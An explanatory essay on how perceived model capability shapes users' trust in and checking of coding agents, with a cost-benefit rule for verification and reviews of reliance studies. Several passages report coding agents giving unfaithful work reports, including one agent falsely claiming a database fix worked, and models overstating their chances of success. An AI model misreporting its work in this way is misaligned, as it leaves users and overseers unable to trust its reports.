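# How Perceived Model Capability Changes Users' Trust in AI Agents

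## What agents do and what it means to trust or check them

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to take a series of actions towards a goal, such as running code or sending messages. People who give work to an agent have to decide how much of it to check, and they decide partly on how capable they believe the model is. This belief, called the model's perceived capability, can differ from what the model can actually do. Users form it from product names, prices, published test scores and their own experience, any of which can mislead them. Psychologists and engineers have studied trust in machines for decades, mostly with autopilots, industrial controllers and warning systems, but research on agents is much newer.

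Suppose a developer runs an online shop that charges the wrong total whenever a customer enters two discount codes. The developer describes the fault in a sentence or two and asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent's software sends the request to the model, along with a list of tools for searching the code, opening and editing files, and running commands. The model replies with a call to one of these tools. The software executes the call, adds the result to the text that the model receives next, and the cycle repeats. The agent opens the file that computes prices, finds the faulty calculation, changes six lines and runs the shop's tests. One test fails, so the agent edits the code again and reruns the tests. When they all pass, it writes a short report giving the cause, the change and the test result. The job might take thirty actions, and the developer need not have seen any of them.

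The model is the trained program that produces those replies, and a release is a version of it that the maker publishes. Makers usually offer several models at once, from small and cheap to large and expensive, and may keep some for paying customers. A model's tier is its place in that range. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that lets people compare models. SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, applies each proposed fix to the code and runs tests on it (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*).

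Users act on differences between models. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 73% said they matched the model to the difficulty of the task, and only 27% said they usually kept the tool's default. These are self-reports from volunteers and paid survey participants, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

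A model's capability is separate from how freely it runs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on agent design, treats autonomy as a choice that developers make and sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same model could suggest single lines while the shop's developer does the repair, or do the whole repair overnight. This complicates any evidence about perceived capability. If a company ships a stronger model with looser default settings, users may check less because of the settings, whatever they think of the model.

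### Where a user can check

Checking is anything a user does to find out whether the agent's actions or output are right. In the discount repair, the developer has six chances to check.

The earliest chance to check an agent's work comes before it has changed anything, when the user can ask for a plan and approve or correct it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a planning mode in which it can read the source files but not edit them. A plan might show that the agent means to apply the second discount to the already reduced price, when the shop's policy is to apply both to the full price. Such a misunderstanding is easy to fix at this stage. Misunderstandings of this kind are also the reason users most often give for intervening, cited by 65% of respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey.

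Once the work starts, the user can approve or refuse single actions through permission prompts, in which the agent requests approval before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code by default requests approval for every file write and every shell command. Users can instead choose a setting that accepts file edits automatically or one that skips all permission checks. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, the model makes the permission decisions while separate safeguards monitor its actions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has comparable settings. It can ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave its sandbox (a closed-off area of the computer), or never ask. Users can also send eligible prompts to a second agent for review. Auto-approve is the general name for a setting that lets the agent act without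 asking the user each time.

A user can also watch the agent's output as it scrolls past and interrupt when something looks wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they did this.

Once the agent finishes, the developer can still read the changes, usually as a diff, which marks the lines the agent added and removed. Of the same respondents, 56% inspected diffs. Six changed lines are easy to read, but agents tend to write more than they need to. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared agents' fixes in a version of SWE-bench with the benchmark's own reference fixes and found the agents' fixes consistently longer, even where success rates were high. Running automated tests takes less reading, and 38% of respondents relied on them. But if the agent wrote the test along with the fix, a pass is not independent evidence, as Wang and colleagues point out, and the user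 has to check the test too.

An agent's final report is the easiest evidence to read, but it is a poor basis for trust. Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents with records of what the agents had done. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was contradicted or unsupported by the record. One session from the same collection closely resembles the discount repair. A user complained that a program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist in time. But the new code discarded every database instruction it received, because each one began with a comment. The false claim came to light only when the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

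None of these checks can replace the others. A diff shows which lines changed, but not whether the agent opened a file of payment passwords or ran a command that deleted data outside the project, so a user who reads every diff carefully may still let such actions through. Effort also doesn't guarantee a correct judgement. Wang and colleagues define verifiability as the expected agreement between the user's judgement of an output and the true answer, so verifiability can be low even when a user spends an hour checking a long, plausible change.

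### Trust, reliance and checking

The standard account of trust in machines comes from Lee and See's 2004 paper *Trust in automation*, which reviewed studies of autopilots, navigation systems, process control and other automation. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. An "agent" in this definition is any person or machine that acts on someone's behalf.

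They place this attitude in a chain borrowed from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the shop example, the developer might believe that this model seldom breaks pricing code and so be comfortable giving it the job, which is trust. That trust might lead the developer to intend to use the fix, and then to put it into the live shop. This last step is reliance, the behaviour of letting an agent act or using its output.

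Lee and See list other factors that affect every link of that chain: workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and operators' confidence in their own skill. They conclude that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. In the process-control experiments they review, operators with high self-confidence and low trust in the automatic controller tended to work by hand, while those with low self-confidence tended to rely on it. Two developers with the same opinion of a coding agent could therefore treat its fix differently if one wrote the pricing code and the other joined last week.

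For the sake of discussion, they describe reliance as switching the automation on or off, which they acknowledge is a simplification. The simplification matters more for coding agents, because reliance and checking are separate behaviours, and a developer can use an agent's fix and also inspect it closely.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives a definition of trust between people at work that is more relevant to checking. It defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other. Being willing involves no risk until the person acts on it. In the model, a person compares their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation and takes the risk if their trust is greater. The shop's developer might therefore accept a new help page unread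 but check a change to the payment code line by line, without changing their opinion of the agent.

In this model, Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as an example of declining to take the risk. They advise researchers to score it in reverse, so that more monitoring counts as less trusting behaviour. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) summarises a stronger view, held by some philosophers, that a person who monitors somebody is not trusting them in the full sense, because they can only be disappointed by them, not betrayed.

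*Vibe coding* (2025) examined videos of people who program by conversing with an AI system. Their trust varied from one piece of work to another, grew with successful outputs and depended on continued review. Checking was part of how these users came to trust the system, so neither trust nor checking can be reliably inferred from the other, and the two need separate definitions. Trust in an AI agent is a user's belief or attitude that the agent will do the task properly when the user cannot be sure that it will. Checking is the effort the user spends to find out whether the agent does the task properly.

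Mayer and colleagues name three grounds for trusting someone: ability (skill within some domain), benevolence (wishing the trusting person well, apart from any profit in it), and integrity (adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts). Someone can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a junior employee may hesitate to confess a mistake to a brilliant and scrupulous senior manager who has no particular attachment to them.

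Lee and See map this scheme onto machines. Ability becomes performance (what the automation does), integrity becomes process (how it works), and benevolence becomes purpose (why its designers built it). They warn that automation has no intentions of its own and only embodies those of its designers, although people may attribute motives to a machine with human traits such as speech. For a coding agent, ability is whether it can find the pricing error. Integrity, in a limited sense, is whether it keeps to the request and describes its work accurately. Benevolence is mostly a question of whose interests the company that trained the agent had in mind.

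Perceived capability is a belief about ability alone. A higher tier or a better benchmark score may be good evidence that a model can fix more bugs, but a benchmark that scores fixes by running tests doesn't measure whether the model reports its work honestly. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can describe an unfinished job accurately and a finished one inaccurately. A user who stops reading diffs because the new model is stronger may have a reason. If the same user also starts taking the agent's reports at face value, they are treating a belief about its ability as a belief about its integrity.

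Ability is specific to the task. When asked whether you trust somebody, Mayer and colleagues respond, "trust them to do what?" A tier labels the whole model, but the developer needs to know how well it handles discount codes in this particular shop.

### Three users

Cases in which trust, reliance and checking come apart are a good test of the definitions.

A user who approves every permission prompt without reading it relies fully on the agent at those prompts, even though the log records a human decision before each action. This behavior does not show how much the user trusts the agent. The user may be confident in the model or tired after forty harmless requests, and some users who approve prompts this way study the code afterwards. Wu and colleagues found that, of 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least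 one type of action without close review. The share among the other respondents was 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Saying that a user "checks carefully" or "does not check" is therefore incomplete without saying at which stage.

A user might turn on auto-approve but let no change into the shop until it passes a demanding set of tests that colleagues wrote earlier. This user may think poorly of the agent and rely on the tests to keep its mistakes from reaching customers, even though the approval settings alone would suggest nearly unlimited trust. Mayer and colleagues describe how people can likewise cooperate without trust, as when an employee works smoothly with a distrusted colleague because a manager would punish any betrayal. But tests of the shop's prices won't detect an agent leaking a password. For that the user needs a sandbox or restricted access, which limits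 the possible damage but doesn't show whether any particular action was right.

The last user distrusts the agent but relies on its work without checking it. The discount sale starts in ten minutes, nobody else is available, and the developer puts the fix live without opening the diff. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on measuring AI-assisted decisions, notes that a person may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Lee and See's chain also allows for this, since time pressure can keep people from acting on their attitudes.

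The threshold rule of Mayer and colleagues explains the deadline case less well. Under the rule, the developer should have held back, because trust was low and perceived risk was high. A defender can reply that leaving the bug in place would also have done harm, and that Mayer and colleagues say the stakes and the available alternatives affect what people do at a given level of trust. That reply is fair, but if bad alternatives can lead someone to act, an observer who sees the act learns about the alternatives and little about trust.

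### Why common measures miss checking

Researchers usually measure trust by asking users to rate it or by counting how often users accept the system's output. Software companies can collect acceptance figures easily because coding tools record which suggestions a developer keeps. Baltes and colleagues criticise several articles with co-authors from Microsoft, Google or Amazon for treating a high acceptance rate, or adoption in general, as trust. They also found the concept neglected more widely in software engineering, where only one of 13 research articles on trust cited the definition of Mayer and colleagues and built on a related model. Nearly all the information systems articles they reviewed drew on an established model.

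An acceptance rate measures reliance, but not whether the user checked the agent's work before accepting it. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, 10 of them wrong. One developer reads them all and rejects exactly the 10 wrong ones. Another reads none and rejects 10 at random. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, but the first accepts no errors and the second accepts nine on average. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* raises the related objection that acceptance alone can't show whether reliance was appropriate, because that depends on which advice was correct.

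Questionnaires have a different weakness, which is that they measure attitudes rather than behaviour. The developer with the deadline would report low trust while checking nothing, and someone at a bank might report high trust but still read every line because the bank's rules require it. Surveys suggest that distrust and use often go together. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools and nearly half of those did not trust the output. Baltes and colleagues conclude from such figures that adopting a tool involves more than trusting it. Asking people how much they check is better than asking how much they trust, but the answers are still recollections. Wu and colleagues note that the reported frequencies in their own data reflect respondents' perceptions, not observed behaviour.

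To measure checking, a researcher has to record what the user does, such as which diffs they open and for how long, which tests they run, how often they interrupt, or whether they catch an error planted by the experimenter. Each measure captures only part of checking. A study limited to permission prompts would classify a user who approves every prompt but tests the results strictly as someone who never checks. The time a diff stays open is weak evidence that the user read it. Planted errors come closest to measuring what matters because they show whether checking works, but they require a controlled setting and a task whose right answer the experimenter knows.

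These distinctions lead to two questions about trust in powerful models. The first is whether higher perceived capability reduces checking. The cleanest test would give people identical work under different model names, tiers or scores and record what they inspect. Less checking would not necessarily be a mistake, since a more reliable agent needs less checking. The standard is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability on the task. The second question is how users respond to a visible failure, an error they notice and remember, whether or not it is typical of the system. Does their trust fall further than one error justifies, and do they change how much they check, or only what they say about the agent?

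## How much checking an agent's work deserves

To judge whether a user checks an agent's work too little or too much, we need a standard for how much checking the work deserves. In 1986 the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed such a standard for manufacturers receiving deliveries of parts. Under his rule, a manufacturer compares the share of parts that are defective with the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share is higher, the manufacturer inspects every part, and if it is lower, none. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's manufacturing blog, accepts the logic but notes that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess because most of it is damage to the company's reputation.

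Deming's formula leaves out the chance that the inspector misses the defect. People who read an agent's changes miss plenty, so a rule for agents needs four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the work contains a serious error, *d* the chance that checking finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss that the user avoids by finding it, and *c* the cost of the check. A user who accepts the work unchecked loses *p* × *L* on average. A user who checks pays *c* every time and still suffers the loss when an error slips past, which comes to *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Checking is therefore cheaper when

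*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

The loss avoided is smaller than the damage an error would do, because a user who finds the error still has to deal with it. In the formal model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker who catches an error redoes the task, which takes extra work and may fail again. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an expected-value analysis of who should watch for faults, counts false alarms as well as misses. The time a developer wastes by wrongly rejecting a good fix therefore belongs in *c*.

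### A worked example in minutes

In the example of the shop whose checkout mishandles two discount codes, checking the agent's fix might take 10 minutes and catch 60% of serious errors, with each one caught saving 300 minutes of refunds and repairs. The threshold is then an error rate of 10 / (0.6 × 300), or 5.6%. Checking would save time on average with an older model that makes a serious error in 10% of such fixes, but not with a newer one that does so in 3%.

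The developer is pleased with the newer model and now asks it to rewrite the whole checkout. Checking takes 20 minutes and catches only 40% of serious errors, but an error that reaches customers would take up 2,400 minutes. The threshold for checking falls to 20 / (0.4 × 2,400), or 2.1%, so the same 3% error rate now justifies checking.

| Model and task | Chance of serious error | Threshold | Average loss avoided by checking | Cost of checking |
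| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older model, discount fix | 10% | 5.6% | 18 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Newer model, discount fix | 3% | 5.6% | 5.4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Newer model, checkout rewrite | 3% | 2.1% | 28.8 minutes | 20 minutes |

The numbers are invented, and keeping the error rate at 3% understates the risk, because a larger job offers more chances to go wrong. The result also depends on the stakes growing faster than the time an effective check takes. If checking the rewrite took 80 minutes, the threshold would be 8.3%, well above the 3% error rate, and the developer would do better to skip the check. The example does show that a more capable model justifies less checking only if the task stays the same, so the developer has to redo the calculation when the task changes.

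*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that, for agents that act on stored information, the best choice between acting and verifying depends on the consequences of the action even when the uncertainty is fixed. A score of uncertainty alone therefore cannot determine that choice. A model's tier or benchmark score has the same limitation, since it helps estimate *p* but not *L*.

The lower detection rate for the rewrite is also an assumption, though a reasonable one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which success depends on whether signs of trouble are visible in time and whether the person can recognise them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that supervising an agent means tracking a large, mixed stream of information, and a longer job produces more of it. Detection can be very poor even for experts. Huang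 and colleagues fitted their model to 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician, and inferred that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. They present this to illustrate how to fit the model, and one clinician's detection rate is weak evidence about anyone else's.

### Choosing among several checks

Users rarely have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for agents that pass work along a chain. Under this rule, each further level of checking should prevent additional loss at least equal to the resources it uses. Suppose the 10-minute check of the discount fix consists of one minute running old tests, which catch 25% of serious errors, and nine minutes reading the diff, which catches another 35%. With the newer model, the tests save 2.25 minutes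 on average and reading the diff saves 3.15, so a sensible user would run the tests and skip the reading. With the older model, both steps save more time than they take.

The same analysis shows that checking a step's inputs cannot catch an error made in the step itself. For example, approving an agent's plan does not protect a developer from a typo in the code.

Users can also use a quick check to decide when to do a thorough one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), on verifying the reasoning of AI models, derives a policy with two cut-offs for the quick check's score. The policy accepts work that scores above the upper cut-off, rejects work that scores below the lower one, and sends only the rest to a thorough check. The upper cut-off is the checking rule with *d* set to 1. The lower one covers a case the rule leaves out, where the work is so likely to be wrong that the user should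 discard it without reading it.

### Calibrated trust, overreliance and under-reliance

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, defines calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. Under the rule, a user with calibrated trust has the right *p* for the kind of task at hand. The developer who expects the newer model to fail at 3% of discount fixes is calibrated for those fixes. If the developer also expects 3% for checkout rewrites and the true figure is 12%, the developer trusts the model too much on rewrites. A calibrated user can still check too little by underestimating how much harm an error would do.

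Overreliance is using output that the user should have rejected, and underreliance is rejecting or redoing output that the user should have used. The usual test of both is whether the output was correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) says that appropriate reliance is commonly defined as agreeing with an AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, but that the literature does not define the term well.

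A good decision can have a bad result. The developer who skips the check on a 3% risk will put a faulty fix live about three times in a hundred. Each of those is overreliance by the usual test, even though checking every fix would not have been worthwhile. Someone who never checks the model with a 10% risk gets a good result nine times out of ten but is still checking too little. It helps to use "overreliance" and "under-reliance" only for single pieces of output, and to judge the amount of checking by the rule.

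### The average level of trust and the ability to tell good from bad

Two people can trust an agent equally and get very different value from it. In the example described earlier, an agent makes 100 changes, 10 of them wrong, and two developers each accept 90. One rejects the 10 wrong changes, while the other rejects 10 at random. Advising the second developer to trust the agent less would achieve little, because that developer already rejects the right number of changes and needs a way to find the wrong ones.

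Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to measure this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information, and anyone above it over-relies on the AI. They also calculate the best score anyone could get while accepting the AI's advice as often as the participants did. The gap between the ideal decision-maker's score and this best score is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting advice too often or too seldom. The gap between this best score and the participants' actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

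Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had people answer law-school admission questions with AI advice and suspected that explanations made them over-rely on it. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their scores very little. Almost all of the gap between their score and the ideal one came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The size of that gap is uncertain because Guo and colleagues estimated the ideal score from the same answers and so probably set it too high, but a more cautious estimate led them to the same conclusion.

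Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure more directly how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, by having them answer before and after they see the AI's advice. The first score is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. A perfect judge would score 100% on both. In their experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half of the advice was wrong by design. When the advice came without explanations, participants switched to correct advice 30% of the time and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time.

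Participants switched to the AI's answer 28% of the time when it was wrong, almost as often as when it was right. This suggests that they were mostly keeping their first answer, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% of cases in which participants resisted wrong advice as evidence that they could recognise it. When the AI also highlighted the words that led to its verdict, participants switched to correct advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, so they distinguished between the two, but only slightly.

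If an AI is usually right, people can make more appropriate decisions by following it more often, without getting better at judging its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they also made people follow the AI more, and that increase did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice.

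Neither measure transfers easily to agents. Both need the person's own answer for comparison, which a developer who delegates a repair never writes. Schemmer and colleagues also count reliance as appropriate only when the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. This is a strange standard for a very strong model. In an example they cite from earlier work, automation is right 99% of the time and the human 50%, so the sensible policy is always to rely on the automation. Someone who did so would only match the automation's accuracy, so their reliance would not count as appropriate.

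### Why people skip checks

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people already do something like what the rule prescribes. They see overreliance as a strategic choice rather than an inevitable bias, with people weighing the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right.

Five studies tested the idea with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, was higher for mazes on a 25-by-25 grid than on a 10-by-10 grid. On a 50-by-50 grid, highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance, but describing the route in words ("left, up, right") did not, presumably because following the words took as much work as solving the maze.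 A highlight that changed colour where the route went through a wall reduced overreliance to zero, though only 15 people saw it. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the rule's terms, people checked more when *c* was lower or *L* was higher.

The studies barely examine *p*. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately withheld the AI's accuracy and gave no feedback during the main trials, to keep differences in trust from affecting the results. The studies therefore provide good evidence that people respond to the effort of checking and to the stakes, but no evidence on whether people check less when they believe the AI is more capable.

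Explanations don't always make checking easier. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found that explanations based on features of the input reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. This is nearly the opposite of the maze result, probably because anyone can see a line crossing a wall, but judging whether an AI weighed the right features requires some idea of the answer. A diff is closer to a feature-based explanation, because a developer who does not understand the pricing code will learn little from six highlighted lines.

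Users of agents describe similar trade-offs. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reported adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some chose to pay less attention when a task did not seem to need more. But others realised only afterwards that their attention had slipped, so the cost-benefit account cannot explain every missed check.

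### Unknown error rates, clustered errors and other people's losses

The rule requires users to know *p*, and they do not. They have to estimate it from product names, published scores and their own experience, which accumulates slowly. Baudin's post uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every error rate as equally likely. After *n* jobs without an error, the estimated chance of an error in the next is 1 / (*n* + 2). On that basis the developer would need 17 error-free discount fixes in a row to get below the 5.6% threshold, and 47 error-free checkout rewrites to get below 2.1%. Few shops will ever commission 47 rewrites, let alone from one release of a model. Prior knowledge of similar models would reduce the number of jobs needed, but errors that the developer's checks missed would make the record look better than it is.

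Users often only need to know whether the error rate is above or below the threshold. For the checkout rewrite, a developer who cannot decide whether the error rate is 3% or 15% should check either way. For the discount fix, the same uncertainty does affect the choice, but choosing wrong loses fairly little time. An unnecessary check at 3% wastes about five minutes, and a skipped check at 15% loses 17 minutes on average. Early checks also help the user estimate *p*, a benefit the rule doesn't include. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) does this formally, estimating an AI's unknown pattern of errors from a pilot set of items that both the AI and a human have judged.

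People may know *d* even less well. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts from researchers who program. Respondents' confidence in their evaluation of the AI's code was not reliably associated with the checks they reported, but it was associated with their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Users may therefore feel sure they checked well only because they think highly of the model.

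Errors also come in clusters, which makes an average error rate misleading. Suppose the newer model makes three serious errors in 100 small fixes, all among the ten that involve discount codes. The error rate for those ten is 30%, and checking only them takes 100 minutes and saves 540 on average. Checking all 100 would take 1,000 minutes to save the same 540, while someone going by the 3% average would check none. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) generalizes this result. If total resources are fixed and every check uses the same amount, checking should start where it reduces error most.

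Checking is not always most useful where errors are most common. The same analysis includes conditions in which the checker fails on the same cases as the workers. If the developer misunderstands the discount policy in the same way as the agent, the chance of catching an error might fall from 60% to 10%. Checking a discount fix would then take ten minutes and save only nine on average, despite the 30% error rate. The developer needs someone who knows the policy to check the fix, or tests that such a person wrote. Schemmer and colleagues make a related distinction between systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, and random ones, which have no pattern. If all errors were random, the user could do no better than decide once whether to rely on the system.

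The hardest objection is that some losses fall on other people. Suppose a faulty discount fix takes up 100 minutes of the developer's time, but 900 minutes in total once the shop and its customers are included. With the 10-minute check, checking is worthwhile for the developer if the model's error rate is above 16.7%, but for everyone together the threshold is 1.9%. If the model errs 10% of the time, a developer who counts only their own losses will skip a check that is worthwhile for the group. The burden of checking can also move to others. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) notes that every reader who wants to verify a scientific paper has to reconstruct its argument. A colleague who receives agent code that the developer hasn't read is in much the same position.

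Huang and colleagues show that this conflict can make a better AI harmful to an employer. In their model, workers weigh their own effort and losses, while the employer usually has more at stake. Workers who are poor at finding errors may hand a more capable AI tasks that they would have done better themselves, which lowers the quality of their work. Even a small improvement in the AI may be enough to move a worker from doing the job by hand to delegating it unchecked. This can happen even though no one in the model is biased or mistaken about the AI. When workers were instead allowed to overestimate the AI's success rate, a better AI was harmful under a wider range of conditions.

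Despite these objections, the rule is still useful for comparing cases, provided that *p* refers to the task at hand and *L* includes everyone's losses. In an experiment that puts different model names on identical work, all four quantities are the same under every name, so the work gives participants no reason to check more under one name than another. Participants who check less when the name suggests a more capable model may be reasoning sensibly from past experience, but they have the wrong *p* for this work. Records of real use are harder to judge because people who move to a stronger model may also give it larger jobs. Even an unchanged amount of checking could then be too little, and determining whether it is requires some estimate of the losses an error would cause.

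## How users judge what a model can do

A model's perceived capability varies from task to task. The shop's developer might think the agent has a 97% chance of fixing a discount fault, an 80% chance of rewriting the checkout and a 20% chance of drafting a sound contract with a supplier. Users rely on these beliefs to estimate *p*, the chance of a serious error in the checking rule. The agent's actual success rates may be higher or lower than users believe.

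Perceived capability is separate from both trust and liking. A developer may enjoy using an agent because it is quick and does the dull parts of the job, but still expect it to get some prices wrong.

Users judge a model by its name, price and published scores, but also by colleagues' opinions, what the interface shows, how the output reads and how earlier jobs turned out.

### What the interface shows

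In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant that displays more functions seems more capable. They had 270 US Reddit users install a browser extension that added a panel labelled "AI Assistant" to a page with a post about COVID-19 vaccines. Some participants saw only a summary of the post, while others also saw topic tags and a fact-check. About half of each group also saw a short rationale for the output. The researchers had prepared all the text in advance, so everyone in a given condition read the same words.

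Participants who saw three functions rated the assistant as clearly broader, with a standardised effect of 0.40. The effect on perceived intelligence was only 0.13 and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. Trust in the assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence did not reliably change. Adding a rationale made no measurable difference to perceived intelligence.

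In the same data, people who thought the assistant was broader also tended to think it was more intelligent, and those who thought it was more intelligent tended to trust its ability more. The randomised comparison gives little support to the idea that adding functions builds trust, although a survey alone would have suggested it. A small effect is still possible, because Mao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, and their estimates for intelligence and ability were both positive. Participants saw the assistant only once and gave it no work to do, so the experiment measured opinions of an embedded assistant, not how people check an agent.

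### How the output reads

Once a model has produced something, users can judge it by its writing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most had no special knowledge of the subjects, so they had to rely largely on the model's explanation. The researchers took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned internally, which users do not normally see.

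The models had usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, a measure called the area under the curve (AUC). For people who read the model's ordinary explanations, the AUC was 59% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

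People also overestimated how accurate the models were on multiple-choice questions. That result is harder to interpret because the researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Someone with a fair idea of a model's accuracy on ordinary questions could have overestimated its accuracy on these. The selection matters less for the AUC, which only measures how well people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

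A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident with a short explanation than with none, and more confident still with a long one. Long explanations did not help them spot errors, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.57 for no explanation. If the same holds for agents, a longer report on the discount repair would make the agent seem more competent without helping the developer tell whether the repair works.

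Participants responded sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants judged more accurately how likely the model was to be right and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not tell you the correct one.

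That remedy depends on the model estimating its own chances of success accurately, and it is doubtful that agents can. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models could predict their success at a task. All of them were overconfident, and several leading models became more so as they worked through tasks with many steps. Most could still predict success better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did show improvement. A developer can learn something from an agent's stated confidence, but it will probably be too high.

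### Generalising from answers already seen

Users see a model do only a small part of what they might ask of it, so they have to generalise. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out to measure how people do this. Their human generalisation function takes one question and the model's answer to it, and returns a person's belief that the model will answer another question correctly.

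In the survey, participants read a question and estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey measured this revision. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmark collections and covered subjects from law and literature to arithmetic and logic puzzles.

In a pilot, most pairs of questions were chosen at random, and for most of these pairs, seeing the answer to one question didn't change anyone's beliefs about the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, gives people little reason to revise their view of a model's arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore collected the data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and they drew most of the next stage's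 questions from those pairs. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

People generalised in fairly predictable ways. From the text of the two questions and whether the first answer was right, BERT could predict whether a person's belief would change with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for predictions based only on whether the first answer was right. Wrong answers were also more likely to change beliefs, with the predicted chance of a revision averaging 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

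Users can get worse results from a stronger model if they overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, but sees the stronger one do multivariable calculus and assumes it can do all mathematics. The user then gives it single-variable problems too, which it gets wrong.

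To put numbers on this, suppose there are ten questions of each kind and each right answer saves the user 10 minutes.

| Model | Questions given | Right | Wrong | Result if an error costs 5 minutes | Result if an error costs 60 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 minutes saved | 100 minutes saved |
| Stronger | 30 | 20 | 10 | 150 minutes saved | 400 minutes lost |

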